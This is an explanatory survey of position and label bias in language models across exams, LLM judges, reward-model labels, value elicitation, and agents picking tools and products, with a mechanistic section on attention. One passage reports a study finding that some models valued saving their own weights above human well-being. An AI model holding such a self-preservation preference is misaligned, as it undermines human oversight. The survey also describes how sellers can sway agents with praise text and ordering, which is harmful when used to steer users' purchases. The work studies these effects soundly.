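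The main difference between the portfolio task and the exam questions may be that reasoning on an exam can uncover a fact or an error that puts one option clearly ahead. If two portfolios are about equally attractive, there may be no such fact or error to find, and the model can write a justification for either. Buchanan and Foster suggest that written reasoning may rationalise the position bias instead of reducing it.

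Work on other irrelevant influences also gives little reason to expect more reasoning to help with such choices. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases known from human psychology, though not the effect of option order. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Seven models from four developers answered 30 management scenarios, each with and without the irrelevant influence.

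The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Their answers shifted 0.03 more on average, on a scale where 1 is a shift across the whole range of answers, but this difference could be due to chance. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.

Kraishan found that the amount of reasoning requested often didn't match the amount models produced. When the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5's average use rose only from 437 to 620, and GPT-5.1's stayed at about 117. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model often ignored the limit. A study that changes the limit without counting the tokens used may therefore compare conditions that hardly differ in how much the model reasons.

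### Why longer reasoning can go with more bias

*More Thinking, More Bias*, a paper from spring 2026, compared the length of models' reasoning with their position bias in thirteen reasoning configurations. It reports partial correlations of 0.11 to 0.41, so longer reasoning was associated with more bias even after controlling for other factors. But DeepSeek-R1's overall bias score was small, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues and of Ku.

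These results can all be true, because a model tends to reason longest about the questions it finds hardest, and those are also the ones where position can most influence the answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Without reasoning, it is unsure about 200 of them, and position determines 40% of those answers, or 80. With reasoning, it solves 150 of the 200 but remains unsure about the other 50, and it writes the most about these. If position now determines 60% of those 50 answers, the total falls from 80 to 30.

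In this example, reasoning cuts the number of answers that depend on position from 80 to 30. But the questions with the longest reasoning are the most biased, and position affects them more than before. A test of overall accuracy would show the improvement but not this problem, which would show up in a comparison of long and short reasoning.

A correlation with length therefore cannot show by itself that additional reasoning causes bias. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values distort their estimates, found the opposite correlation. For most of its models, longer reasoning went with less bias. But the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the disfavoured side of a threshold, so the paper warns against treating the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias.

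Reasoning may still have its own effect. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked models' confidence as they reasoned about matched pairs of prompts in tests of social bias. The models grew more confident in whichever answer they were already moving towards. If a bias had entered the reasoning, the model ended up confidently giving different answers to the two prompts. Otherwise, the added confidence helped it settle on the same answer for both.

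Position bias might work in the same way. Further reasoning would make a model more confident in an option it found a good reason for early, wherever that option appears in the list. But if the model leans towards the first option because nothing else separates the options, further reasoning could turn that slight preference into a firm choice. The rise in both α and κ in the portfolio experiment fits this explanation, although Buchanan and Foster did not test it.

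### The newest models

No published test of option order appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in Li and colleagues' study are GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and all the models in Ku's study are older. On the related problem of long documents, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined the evaluations that developers published with four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and found that none separates the model's results by where the task appears in the text.

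Newer models will probably show even smaller gaps on MMLU, because they get more of the questions right. Those smaller gaps would be weak evidence about harder tasks. GPT-5.4, which came after GPT-5.2, still lost half its accuracy on medical diagnosis when the list of candidates grew from 5 to 640.

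## Does order sway models that judge, rank or state preferences?

Order also changes models' judgements and stated preferences, where its effect is harder to recognise than on an exam because there is usually no answer key to show which response is wrong. A model may prefer résumé X in one order and résumé Y in the other. Someone who asks only once sees a clear preference for X, although the model might have chosen any résumé in that position.

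### Résumés and paint colours

Yin and colleagues had models compare pairs of résumés and pairs of wall colours at four levels of quality. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which were for engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents. Each model made 768 résumé comparisons per temperature setting, seeing every pair in both orders and with the names swapped between résumés. It compared each colour pair 50 times in each order. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first option at temperature one. A model unaffected by order would score 50 in every cell.

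| Task and model | Highest quality | Second level | Third level | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

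Every model favoured the first option at the highest level and the second at the lowest, but the models switched at different levels. Because the preference reverses, pooling the results can hide the effect. Averaged over the four levels, Llama 3 8B chose the first résumé 43% of the time, which looks like a mild bias, but its rate at each level was at least 32 percentage points from an even split.

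With three options, some models favoured the middle one. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle résumé in 82 to 92% of comparisons at the three lower levels, but in 9% at the highest, where it favoured the first. At temperature zero, it always picked the middle of three off-white paints. Llama 3 8B did not favour the middle option. For one set of colours, it never chose the middle and chose the first and last equally often.

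Names also mattered, even though the researchers used only common names of white Americans. A model with no preference among the 30 names would have chosen each about 32 times in the comparisons among three résumés. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. GPT-4o-mini spread its choices almost evenly over the names.

Position generally outweighed gender. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 93.6% of the time when both candidates had the same gender and 92.8% of the time when a man competed with a woman. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku were 87.6% and 84.3%. For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports 89.2% for same-gender pairs but two different figures, 72.3% and 86.5%, for mixed pairs. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku on the best résumés, where it chose the woman 71% of the time and position had no significant effect.

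A strong position effect can also conceal a gender bias. With the weakest résumés, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second candidate, so women were chosen exactly half the time regardless of any gender bias. At the second résumé level, where position affected its choices less, it chose the first candidate 41% of the time when that candidate was a woman and 6% of the time when that candidate was a man.

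### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

The three classes that Yin and colleagues distinguish can be written as option *a*'s share of the choices when both orders appear equally often.

| Class | *a*'s share at temperature zero | *a*'s share at temperature one |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for *a* | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for *a* | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

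They chose pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option, so few of their pairs have a clear winner. *Utility Engineering* gives a better example of a robust preference. When GPT-4o was offered a choice between $10,000 and a car, it chose the money whichever option came first.

Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two pale paints, Pale Linen and Oyster, depended on their order. At temperature zero it nearly always named the second colour, so Oyster won whenever Pale Linen came first. But over 600 comparisons at temperature one, it chose Pale Linen 64% of the time. It chose the second colour in 80% of the comparisons for which the paper reports positions. If that rate held for all 600, it chose Pale Linen about 94% of the time when it came second and 34% when it came first. The model preferred Pale Linen overall, but a single question at temperature zero with Pale Linen first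 would have returned Oyster.

Llama 3 8B is plausibly indifferent between beige and off-white. Position determined its choice at temperature zero, and at temperature one it chose beige in 52% of 600 comparisons, which is consistent with chance. Position had only a modest effect at that temperature (60 to 40), so a substantial preference could have shown up.

The method works less well when position still dominates at temperature one. Seven of the twelve résumé pairs showed no significant preference, but in four of those seven the model had chosen the same position at least 99% of the time in the main experiment. A model that always picks the second résumé will pick each one equally often across the two orders, even if it prefers one of them, so its preference in such pairs is better described as undetermined than as absent.

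### Models as judges of text

Lech Mazur (2026) built a public benchmark to measure order effects. A model compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compares them again in the opposite order. When the benchmark launched in April 2026, models chose the story shown first 63% of the time on average, and the median model switched to the other story when the order was reversed in 45% of the pairs it decided.

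Random choices would give a flip rate of 50%, so the median model was only somewhat more consistent than chance on this task. GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate, 66%, which is too far above 50% to arise without a systematic bias towards one position. The models also rated the first story an average of 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, although Mistral Large 3 rated the second higher.

A model can have a low flip rate partly because it often avoids a decisive verdict, which the benchmark allows. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate at launch, 20%, but its coverage was only 55%. Mazur considered ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best of the models that decided most cases.

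The layout of the prompt can change which position a judge favours. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* put the source article either before or after the two summaries. When the article came last, DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals favoured the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first. When the article came first, they favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A finding that a judge "prefers the first answer" therefore applies only to the prompt used in the test.

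### Place and label in judgements of similarity

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the effects of an option's position and its label in a task with no deliberate difference between the options. They showed a June 2023 version of GPT-4 three random sets of five items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first.

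They varied five features of the prompt independently:

- whether the labels were letters or symbols
- which of the two options had which label
- which option came first
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

This gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each group of sets, or 5,760 prompts for all 180 groups. GPT-4 answered 5,447 of them. It chose the first option 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose "B" over "C" 74% of the time.

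The label effect in the experiment was a pull towards "B". "A" marked the reference set and was never an available answer, although Columbia Business School's press release *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) describes the finding as a bias for "Option A".

Most of the model's bias was towards the answer "B" itself. It chose "B" in 80% of cases when asked which set was closer to set A, and in 69% when asked which was farther away. Set B might seem closer to set A because the letters are next to each other in the alphabet, but that would have led the model to favour "C" when asked for the farther set.

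Position had a stronger effect when the label cue was removed. GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time when the options were labelled with letters and 73% when they were labelled with unfamiliar symbols. The effects of position and label could also combine. When the labels were in alphabetical order and the question asked which set was closer, which is probably how most people would word it, GPT-4 answered "B" in 92% of cases.

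In a second experiment, which used single words instead of sets, the researchers told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order and labels. It still chose the first option 64% of the time. The same statement made Llama 3.1 favour the second option instead.

### Preference labels that train other models

Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers marked "better" and "worse", or use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. If another language model marks the answers, its position bias enters the training data.

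The harm from a judge's position bias depends on how the pairs are ordered. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from an old and a new model that are equally good overall. In 60 pairs it prefers the same answer in either order, 30 from each model, and in the other 40 it picks whichever answer comes first. If the new model's answer always comes first, the new model wins 30 + 40 = 70 comparisons, and a model trained on these labels learns to prefer the new model's style. If the order is random, each model wins about 50 and the systematic error disappears, but 40 of the labels are still noise, which wastes data.

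Reward models can depend on the order of the answers they judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reordering the answers changed the score of the reward model RRM-7B by 46.2 points on a test of instruction following. It changed the scores of two versions of RM-R1-7B by 10 to 12 points on a different test. The paper's method randomises the order while collecting rewards.

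Position effects can also become part of the standard that methods are tested against. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses a model judge's choices to represent the tastes of different personas. It tests every personalisation method against the same table of choice probabilities, which includes display-order effects, so a method can do well partly by matching those effects.

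Order had little effect on the judge in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which ranked five answers at a time. Across 15,000 rankings, an answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position. This is close to the 20% expected if position had no effect, but the researchers still randomised the order.

### Reading a model's values from forced choices

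Some researchers try to find out what a model values by making it choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. A typical question offered a choice between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers fitted a numerical value to each outcome and concluded that some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

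A format that forces a choice will record a preference even if the model has none. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) gave models 200 pairs of candidates with identical traits, listed in different orders, and asked them to pick one. Claude declined every time, explaining that it could not meaningfully distinguish the two.

*Utility Engineering* averages a model's answers over both orders, so answering "A" both times counts as indifference. It supports this reading with a choice between money and a car. In both orders, GPT-4o chose the car when the alternative was $1,000 and the money when it was $10,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" both times. This is good evidence that the model has real preferences and that position decides its answer when it values the options about equally.

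GPT-4o may slightly prefer either the car or the $3,000 even though it answers "A" in both orders. If more money is always better, only one sum can be worth exactly as much as the car. So if GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $2,900 and $3,100, position would be overriding a small preference at at least one of those sums. The paper reports only three amounts, so the range of sums over which position decides the answer is unknown.

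Averaging also understates preferences. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, who collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 model judges, describe a judge's choice between items *i* and *j* as

log-odds of choosing i = s_i − s_j + a·b

Here *s* is the judge's underlying score for each item, *b* is its bias towards the first position, and *a* is 1 if *i* comes first and −1 if it comes second. If the scores differ by 0.5 in *i*'s favour and the bias is strong, at 3, the judge chooses *i* 97% of the time when it comes first and 8% when it comes second, an average of 52%. Without the position term, it would choose *i* 62% of the time.

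In this model, averaging keeps the direction of the preference but reduces its strength, more so for judges with stronger position effects. That complicates comparisons between models. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models have more decisive preferences, but their averaged answers would also look more decisive if they had weaker position effects.

Even after the effect of order is removed, a model's choices may not reflect one consistent set of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presented options in both orders and four wordings, on subjects including jokes and moral dilemmas. Several underlying rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

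### Do flips happen only between near-equal items?

The best defence of these models is that order changes their choice mainly when the options are almost equally good, so the choice matters little. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and Vosoughi, 2024) found that position bias depends strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. Mazur's benchmark uses near-identical stories, and Yin and colleagues deliberately chose close options, so their high flip rates are weak evidence about easier comparisons. Even the fragile preferences that Yin and colleagues found were mostly slight, and the strongest among the résumés was a 66 to 34 split.

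The study of summaries tested part of this defence by measuring how similar the two summaries in each pair were. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.876 for pairs on which a judge flipped and 0.868 for pairs it judged consistently, a negligible difference, so similarity does not predict the flips. This does not establish how much harm the flips do, because similar texts can differ in quality, for instance if one contains a serious error, and nearly all the pairs were close to paraphrases.

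To tell whether order leads a model to choose the worse item, one must know which item is better. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote résumés for 14 jobs and made stronger or weaker versions by adding desirable qualifications or removing required ones. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the intended rankings, with an average agreement of 81%. Four recent open models then compared pairs of résumés in both orders.

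All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these two models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. That does not strictly follow from this figure alone, because the models could also declare a tie, but the stronger candidate clearly lost an advantage they had earned through their qualifications.

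When the models chose one of four résumés, they were still most likely to choose the strongest, but its chances were highest when it was listed last and fell as it moved up the list. Many of the choices that changed with the order may have been between nearly equal résumés, but an employer who relied on one ordering would sometimes reject the better-qualified applicant because of the order.

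## Do AI agents buy products and pick tools by their place in the list?

AI agents, which are language models that act on a user's behalf, often choose by position in the list when products or tools are nearly alike. A clear difference in price or ability usually outweighs position, but not in every model. Each purchase or tool call sends business to a supplier, so whoever controls the list's order can profit from this tendency.

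### Choosing between similar tools

Agents find many of their tools in registries, public directories where each provider writes its own listing. Wang found that GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano both favoured the first of two identical listings by 72 percentage points.

The gap varied by task. On tasks that Wang had held back for a final check, such as running code and analysing data, it was 65 points for nano and 35 for mini. With equivalent but differently worded descriptions, nano's gap was 47 points on the main tasks but 5 on the held-back ones, and the 5-point gap could be due to chance.

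The favoured position also differed between models. In an exploratory experiment with two neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3 and three OpenAI models chose the first tool in 80 to 97% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21%.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used longer lists of real services. They built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models saw every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once. The researchers measured position bias as

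δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/5|

where *P_i* is the share of choices that went to position *i*. This is the share of choices that would have to move for all five positions to be equal. It is 0 for an even spread and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same position. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the highest average, 0.50, and Qwen3-235B the lowest, 0.17. If all of DeepSeek's excess went to one position, that position would receive 70% of the calls instead of 20%.

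Models that strongly favoured one provider within a group generally showed little position bias, and vice versa. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely on position when no provider clearly dominates. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that calls the same provider every time will call each position equally often over the five rotations. Wang's experiments are better evidence for this conclusion because they deliberately varied how much the listings differed.

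### Order against praise and ability

Praise without any factual content can outweigh position. GPT-5.4-nano chose the first of two tools 76% of the time when neither had praise, but chose the second 98% of the time when its description contained four kinds of praise. For GPT-5.4-mini, being listed first and being praised helped a tool about equally. In a registry of five tools, three of the four models tested chose the one with sales language in every trial, wherever it appeared. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance.

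Differences in the tools' abilities had less consistent effects. Some of Wang's requests needed a tool with a high enough numeric limit. One was to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in a single message, and the two tools allowed 3 and 500 recipients. The table shows how often, in percent, nano chose the capable tool on four such tasks, calculated from the averages and order gaps that Wang reports.

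| How the listings gave the limit | Capable tool first | Capable tool second |
|---|---|---|
| In prose, no praise | 73 | 96 |
| In prose, with praise for the weaker tool | 14 | 85 |
| In a separate field, with praise for the weaker tool | 51 | 99 |
| In a separate field, no praise | 78 | 98 |

In all four formats, nano did better when the capable tool came second, although it tended to pick the first tool when the listings were identical. The cause of this reversal is unknown. When the weaker tool was praised, the capable tool lost 59 points if it was listed first but only 11 if it was listed second.

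Nano erred most often when the comparison required more than reading one number. With a 300 MB file and limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, it chose the 5 MB tool, which could not do the job, in half the trials even without praise. Mini was more reliable and always chose the capable tool when the limits were in separate fields and there was no praise.

### What first place is worth in money

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price difference a sales claim or a position can offset. Their agents had to recommend one of two products with the same rating and specifications, shown on cards labelled "Left" and "Right". "Left" always came first, so the reported position effects also include any preference for that word.

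To price a claim, the researchers added it to one card and raised that product's price in steps, showing it equally often in each position. The claim's price is the smallest increase at which the agent chooses the product no more than half the time:

price of the claim = smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here *g* is the increase as a percentage of the original price, and *S(g)* is the share of trials in which the agent still chooses the product. For GPT-4o, a claim that headphones were a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A sentence about a printed serial number was worth 2%. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 99% of the time in both cases, so the choice rate alone would not have shown the difference.

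The same method can put a price on being listed first. The researchers showed agents two identical products without claims and found how much more the first could cost before its share fell to half.

| Model | Extra cost that first place offsets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | over 80% |
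| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% |

At equal prices, all seven models chose the first product almost every time. But once the price difference reached 2%, GPT-4o chose the more expensive product in only 2% of trials, so for this model position served mainly as a tie-breaker. The two largest figures are high because Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely respond to price. A high figure can therefore reflect a strong preference for the first product, low sensitivity to price, or both.

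Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first product here but the second tool in Wang's experiment. The direction of position bias therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a test on tools may not predict how an agent shops.

Across 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time. The average is this low because it includes many trials in which a claim or a price difference decided the choice. In the conditions with the weakest claims, the rate was about 65%.

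A product's place in the list also changed how much a seller's claims helped it. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 25.7% higher price when the product came first and a 13.1% higher price when it came second. "Only a few left in stock" offset 6.1% and 0.9%, respectively.

Position mattered more when the agent saw both product cards in one screenshot. At equal prices, it chose the first product in every trial. When one product cost 30% more, it still chose the first in 78% of trials. It must therefore have chosen the more expensive product in at least 56% of the trials where that product came first, even if it always chose the cheaper one when that was first.

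The effect also appears in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. When neither card had a claim and the prices were equal, Jev always chose the first card.

### Recommendation lists

An agent that recommends films or books may return a whole ranking instead of one choice. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank items for users whose past ratings they knew, then reversed the list of candidates and asked again. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

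τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have an agreement score of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. For films, agreement fell from 0.67 with 10 candidates to 0.47 with 30, meaning the share of film pairs ranked in the same order fell from about 84% to 74%. For books, agreement fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

Random sampling causes some disagreement even when the order stays the same. In one set of ten-film lists that the researchers did not shuffle, repeated rankings agreed at 0.90. Reversing those lists lowered agreement to 0.63, so most of the disagreement there came from the order.

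Bito and colleagues also had the model pick one item at a time, removing each pick from the list before asking again. With 30 films, this raised agreement from 0.47 to 0.69. It also put more of the users' favourite films in the top five, but fewer of their favourite books. Ranking 30 items this way takes up to 30 requests instead of one.

### Where agents showed little position bias

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found little position bias in most of the 13 models they tested. For each model, 1,440 agents saw 48 song titles in random order and picked four whose lyrics they wanted to read. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini favoured early positions, and the effect was modest.

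GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the 13, so different models alone don't explain the contrast with the shopping results. A likely reason is that the agents had a basis for choosing, since the titles differed and every agent had an assigned age, country and favourite genres. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the open models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* strongly favoured early candidates in long lists whose items also differed.

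People preferred early positions much more strongly than the agents did. The human data come from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Hashemi and colleagues suggest the preference was stronger because people can't consider all 48. The comparison is loose because people listened to the songs and decided how many to try, while the agents read titles and had to pick exactly four. The comparison also doesn't show that people would be more biased than agents when choosing between two identical tools.

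### Who gains from the order

Whoever sets the order is the first to benefit. A shopping platform that lists its own product first among otherwise equal products would win nearly every purchase made by an agent like GPT-4o, as long as its price was no higher. With GPT-4o mini, it could charge up to about 14% more before losing half the choices. Search engines already auction positions to advertisers. Wang knows of no such auction in tool registries, but the measured advantage gives registries a reason to start one and providers a reason to pay.

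A retriever, the software that finds candidates for the agent, often determines which tools appear on the list. It typically selects those whose descriptions best match the request. Blankenstein and colleagues found that a close match was also the strongest predictor of the agent's final choice, even when they rotated the order of the tools. A provider that writes its description to resemble likely requests can therefore make its tool more likely both to be listed and to be chosen. If the retriever also sorts by match, the tool gets a higher position too.

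Sellers who cannot control the order can still add praise. In Wang's experiments, the four kinds of praise together multiplied the odds of nano choosing a tool by about 23. Wang models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if all of them add it, their shares return to where they started and each has paid for the text. Only one provider can hold first place, however, so competition for it would mostly enrich whoever sells the position.

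Shuffling the list would remove the advantage of controlling its order, but some sellers would still be favoured over others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared items at the same position in searches by 12 agent models and found that every model favoured some websites over others. It also examined pairs in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents that chose only one of the two typically took the worse item 68% of the time. When the better item came from the favoured site, the figure was 2%.

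### When earlier choices set the order

Position bias can compound if a platform sorts its list by past choices. Suppose two identical tools start in random order, and the platform puts the more popular one first after every 100 calls. If agents choose the first tool 86% of the time, as GPT-5.4-nano did with identical listings, the tool that started first leads by about 86 to 14 after 100 calls. It stays on top, and after 1,000 calls it leads by about 860 to 140. The platform's records then suggest that agents strongly prefer that tool, although only the initial order determined which tool led.

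Sorting tools by popularity locks in an early lead only if agents favour the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead chose the second of two tools 79% of the time. At that rate, the tool listed second leads by 79 to 21 after the first 100 calls and moves to the top. The other tool, now listed second, receives 79 of the next 100 calls, which brings both totals to 100.

Hashemi and colleagues tested a similar feedback loop with songs. In some groups, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the songs listed in random order. In others, the most recommended songs were also listed first. The researchers measured inequality on a scale where 0 means every song gets an equal share of recommendations and values near 1 mean one song gets almost all of them. Average inequality was 0.45 when agents chose independently, 0.71 when they saw the counts, and 0.79 when the counts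 also set the order.

Most of the increase therefore came from seeing the counts, and the further rise from sorting was not statistically reliable. Sorting did move choices further from the models' independent tastes in 12 of the 13 models. But position bias may not explain this shift, because sorting also makes the popular songs easier to identify, and the prompt told agents how the list was sorted. Hashemi and colleagues propose listing the least popular songs first, which would separate the effect of popularity from that of the top position.

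Early choices influenced later ones most in Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models with a modest preference for early positions. In its sorted groups, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with their later shares, but their final shares correlated at only 0.118 with their independent appeal. Human choices moved closer to independent tastes over time in 15 of 16 groups, while the models' choices did not consistently do so.

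Training could make such an advantage harder to remove. Qwen3-8B became more biased towards one tool's provider after Blankenstein and colleagues trained it further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with that tool's description. Song and colleagues warn that training on agents' selections could similarly strengthen existing preferences. If the first-listed tool dominates those selections, a later model might learn to favour that tool's provider by name, and shuffling the list would no longer help.

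## Why do language models favour a position or a label?

Researchers have proposed four main causes: a preference for certain letters, the way a model's architecture passes information from earlier text to later text, patterns in the training data, and the step that links an option to its label. The best evidence comes from interventions, experiments that change a suspected cause and check whether the preference changes. For architecture and training data, this evidence comes mostly from small models or from tasks other than choosing between options.

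### A preference for the letter itself

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* tested the first explanation on 20 models. In a sample of MMLU questions where each letter was correct equally often, Llama-30B answered "A" 35% of the time and "D" 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured "C", answering it 32% of the time.

The paper used two ablations, experiments that each remove one suspected cause. The first shuffled the option letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Because any letter could then mark any position, any remaining imbalance between letters had to come from the letters themselves. The second removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, which left only the effect of position.

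To measure imbalance, the researchers calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions with the right answer at each letter (or position, when there were no letters). They then took the standard deviation of these accuracies, which is zero if they are all equal. The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance in percentage points and its accuracy in percent.

| Format | MMLU, imbalance | MMLU, accuracy | Science questions, imbalance | Science questions, accuracy |
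|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling the letters did not remove the imbalance, and neither did replacing them with other labels, such as numbers or lower-case letters. Deleting the letters reduced it. If position had caused the imbalance, shuffling the letters should have removed it and deleting them should have had no effect.

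Two other models, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still clearly favoured certain positions when the letters were removed, though less than before. In two Llama 2 models, the imbalance grew slightly on two of the three tests, which could happen if their preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled each other out.

The second ablation also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. If a model favours a position only when it answers with a letter, removing the letters would also remove that preference.

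Wei and colleagues counted the individual answers that changed and found that the order of the options mattered more than their letters in the commercial models they tested. The two results are compatible because a new order can change many answers in different directions without producing an overall preference.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a study of 41 open models in which Ok and colleagues express the unevenness of a model's letter choices as the product of two factors. The first is the share of questions whose answer changes with the order of the options, which correlates with the model's accuracy and uncertainty. The second is how unevenly the model spreads its letters over those questions, which correlates with its estimated prior, the probability it gives each letter regardless of content. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that uncertainty determines how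 often order matters and that the letter prior helps determine which option benefits.

The origin of the letter prior is unclear. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* mentions that "A" may be more common in English text than "D", and some of the models it tested did avoid "D". But the ablation paper found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data, so letter frequency can't be the whole explanation. Each model's preference was fairly similar across subjects, which is why the paper could estimate the prior on a few questions and use it to correct the answers to the rest.

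### What reading from left to right does

Language models are transformers, networks that process all tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's representation (the numbers that stand for it) by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions that add up to one. A transformer applies the same learned weights to every token, whereas a standard control network has separate weights for each numbered input. The transformer's dependence on order must therefore have another source.

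One source of position bias is the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. In a list of X, Y and Z, the representation of Z can include information about X and Y, but the representation of X can't include information about the other two. From the second layer on, Z also attends to a representation of Y that already contains some information about X, so information about X reaches Z by more routes than information about Y does.

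Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what this implies for a simplified network that contains only attention. Multiplying the attention weights of successive layers gives the share that each original token contributes to a later one. For every token after the first, they prove that this share is at most

C (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

Here *j* is the token's position, *t* counts the layers, and *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper, and faster for later tokens. In a very deep network of this kind, nearly everything would come from the first token, whatever the text.

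A small example shows how the imbalance builds up. Suppose X, Y and Z are one token each, and every token gives equal attention to itself and each earlier token. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that this is the expected pattern in an untrained network. After one layer, Y is half X and half Y, and Z is a third of each. In the second layer, Z averages these three mixtures, so the share of X in it becomes

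(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%

The shares of Y and Z are 28% and 11%. A third layer raises the share of X to 79%.

Real models do not collapse onto the first token in this way because they have residual connections, which carry a token's previous representation forward and add the attention result to it. The table shows the contributions to Z, in rounded percentages, with and without a residual connection that gives the old representation and the attention result equal weight.

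| Layers | Attention only: X, Y, Z | With residual connection: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 |

With the residual connection, the middle item contributes least from the second layer on. This resembles the U-shaped accuracy called "lost in the middle", where models use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in between.

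However, Z benefits here only because it is the last token. In a real prompt, more text usually follows the options, and the answer comes from the representation of the final token. If the example has a fourth token after the options, that token's representation after two layers draws 26% from X, 19% from Y, 16% from Z and 39% from the fourth token itself. The residual connection alone therefore gives no advantage to the option listed last.

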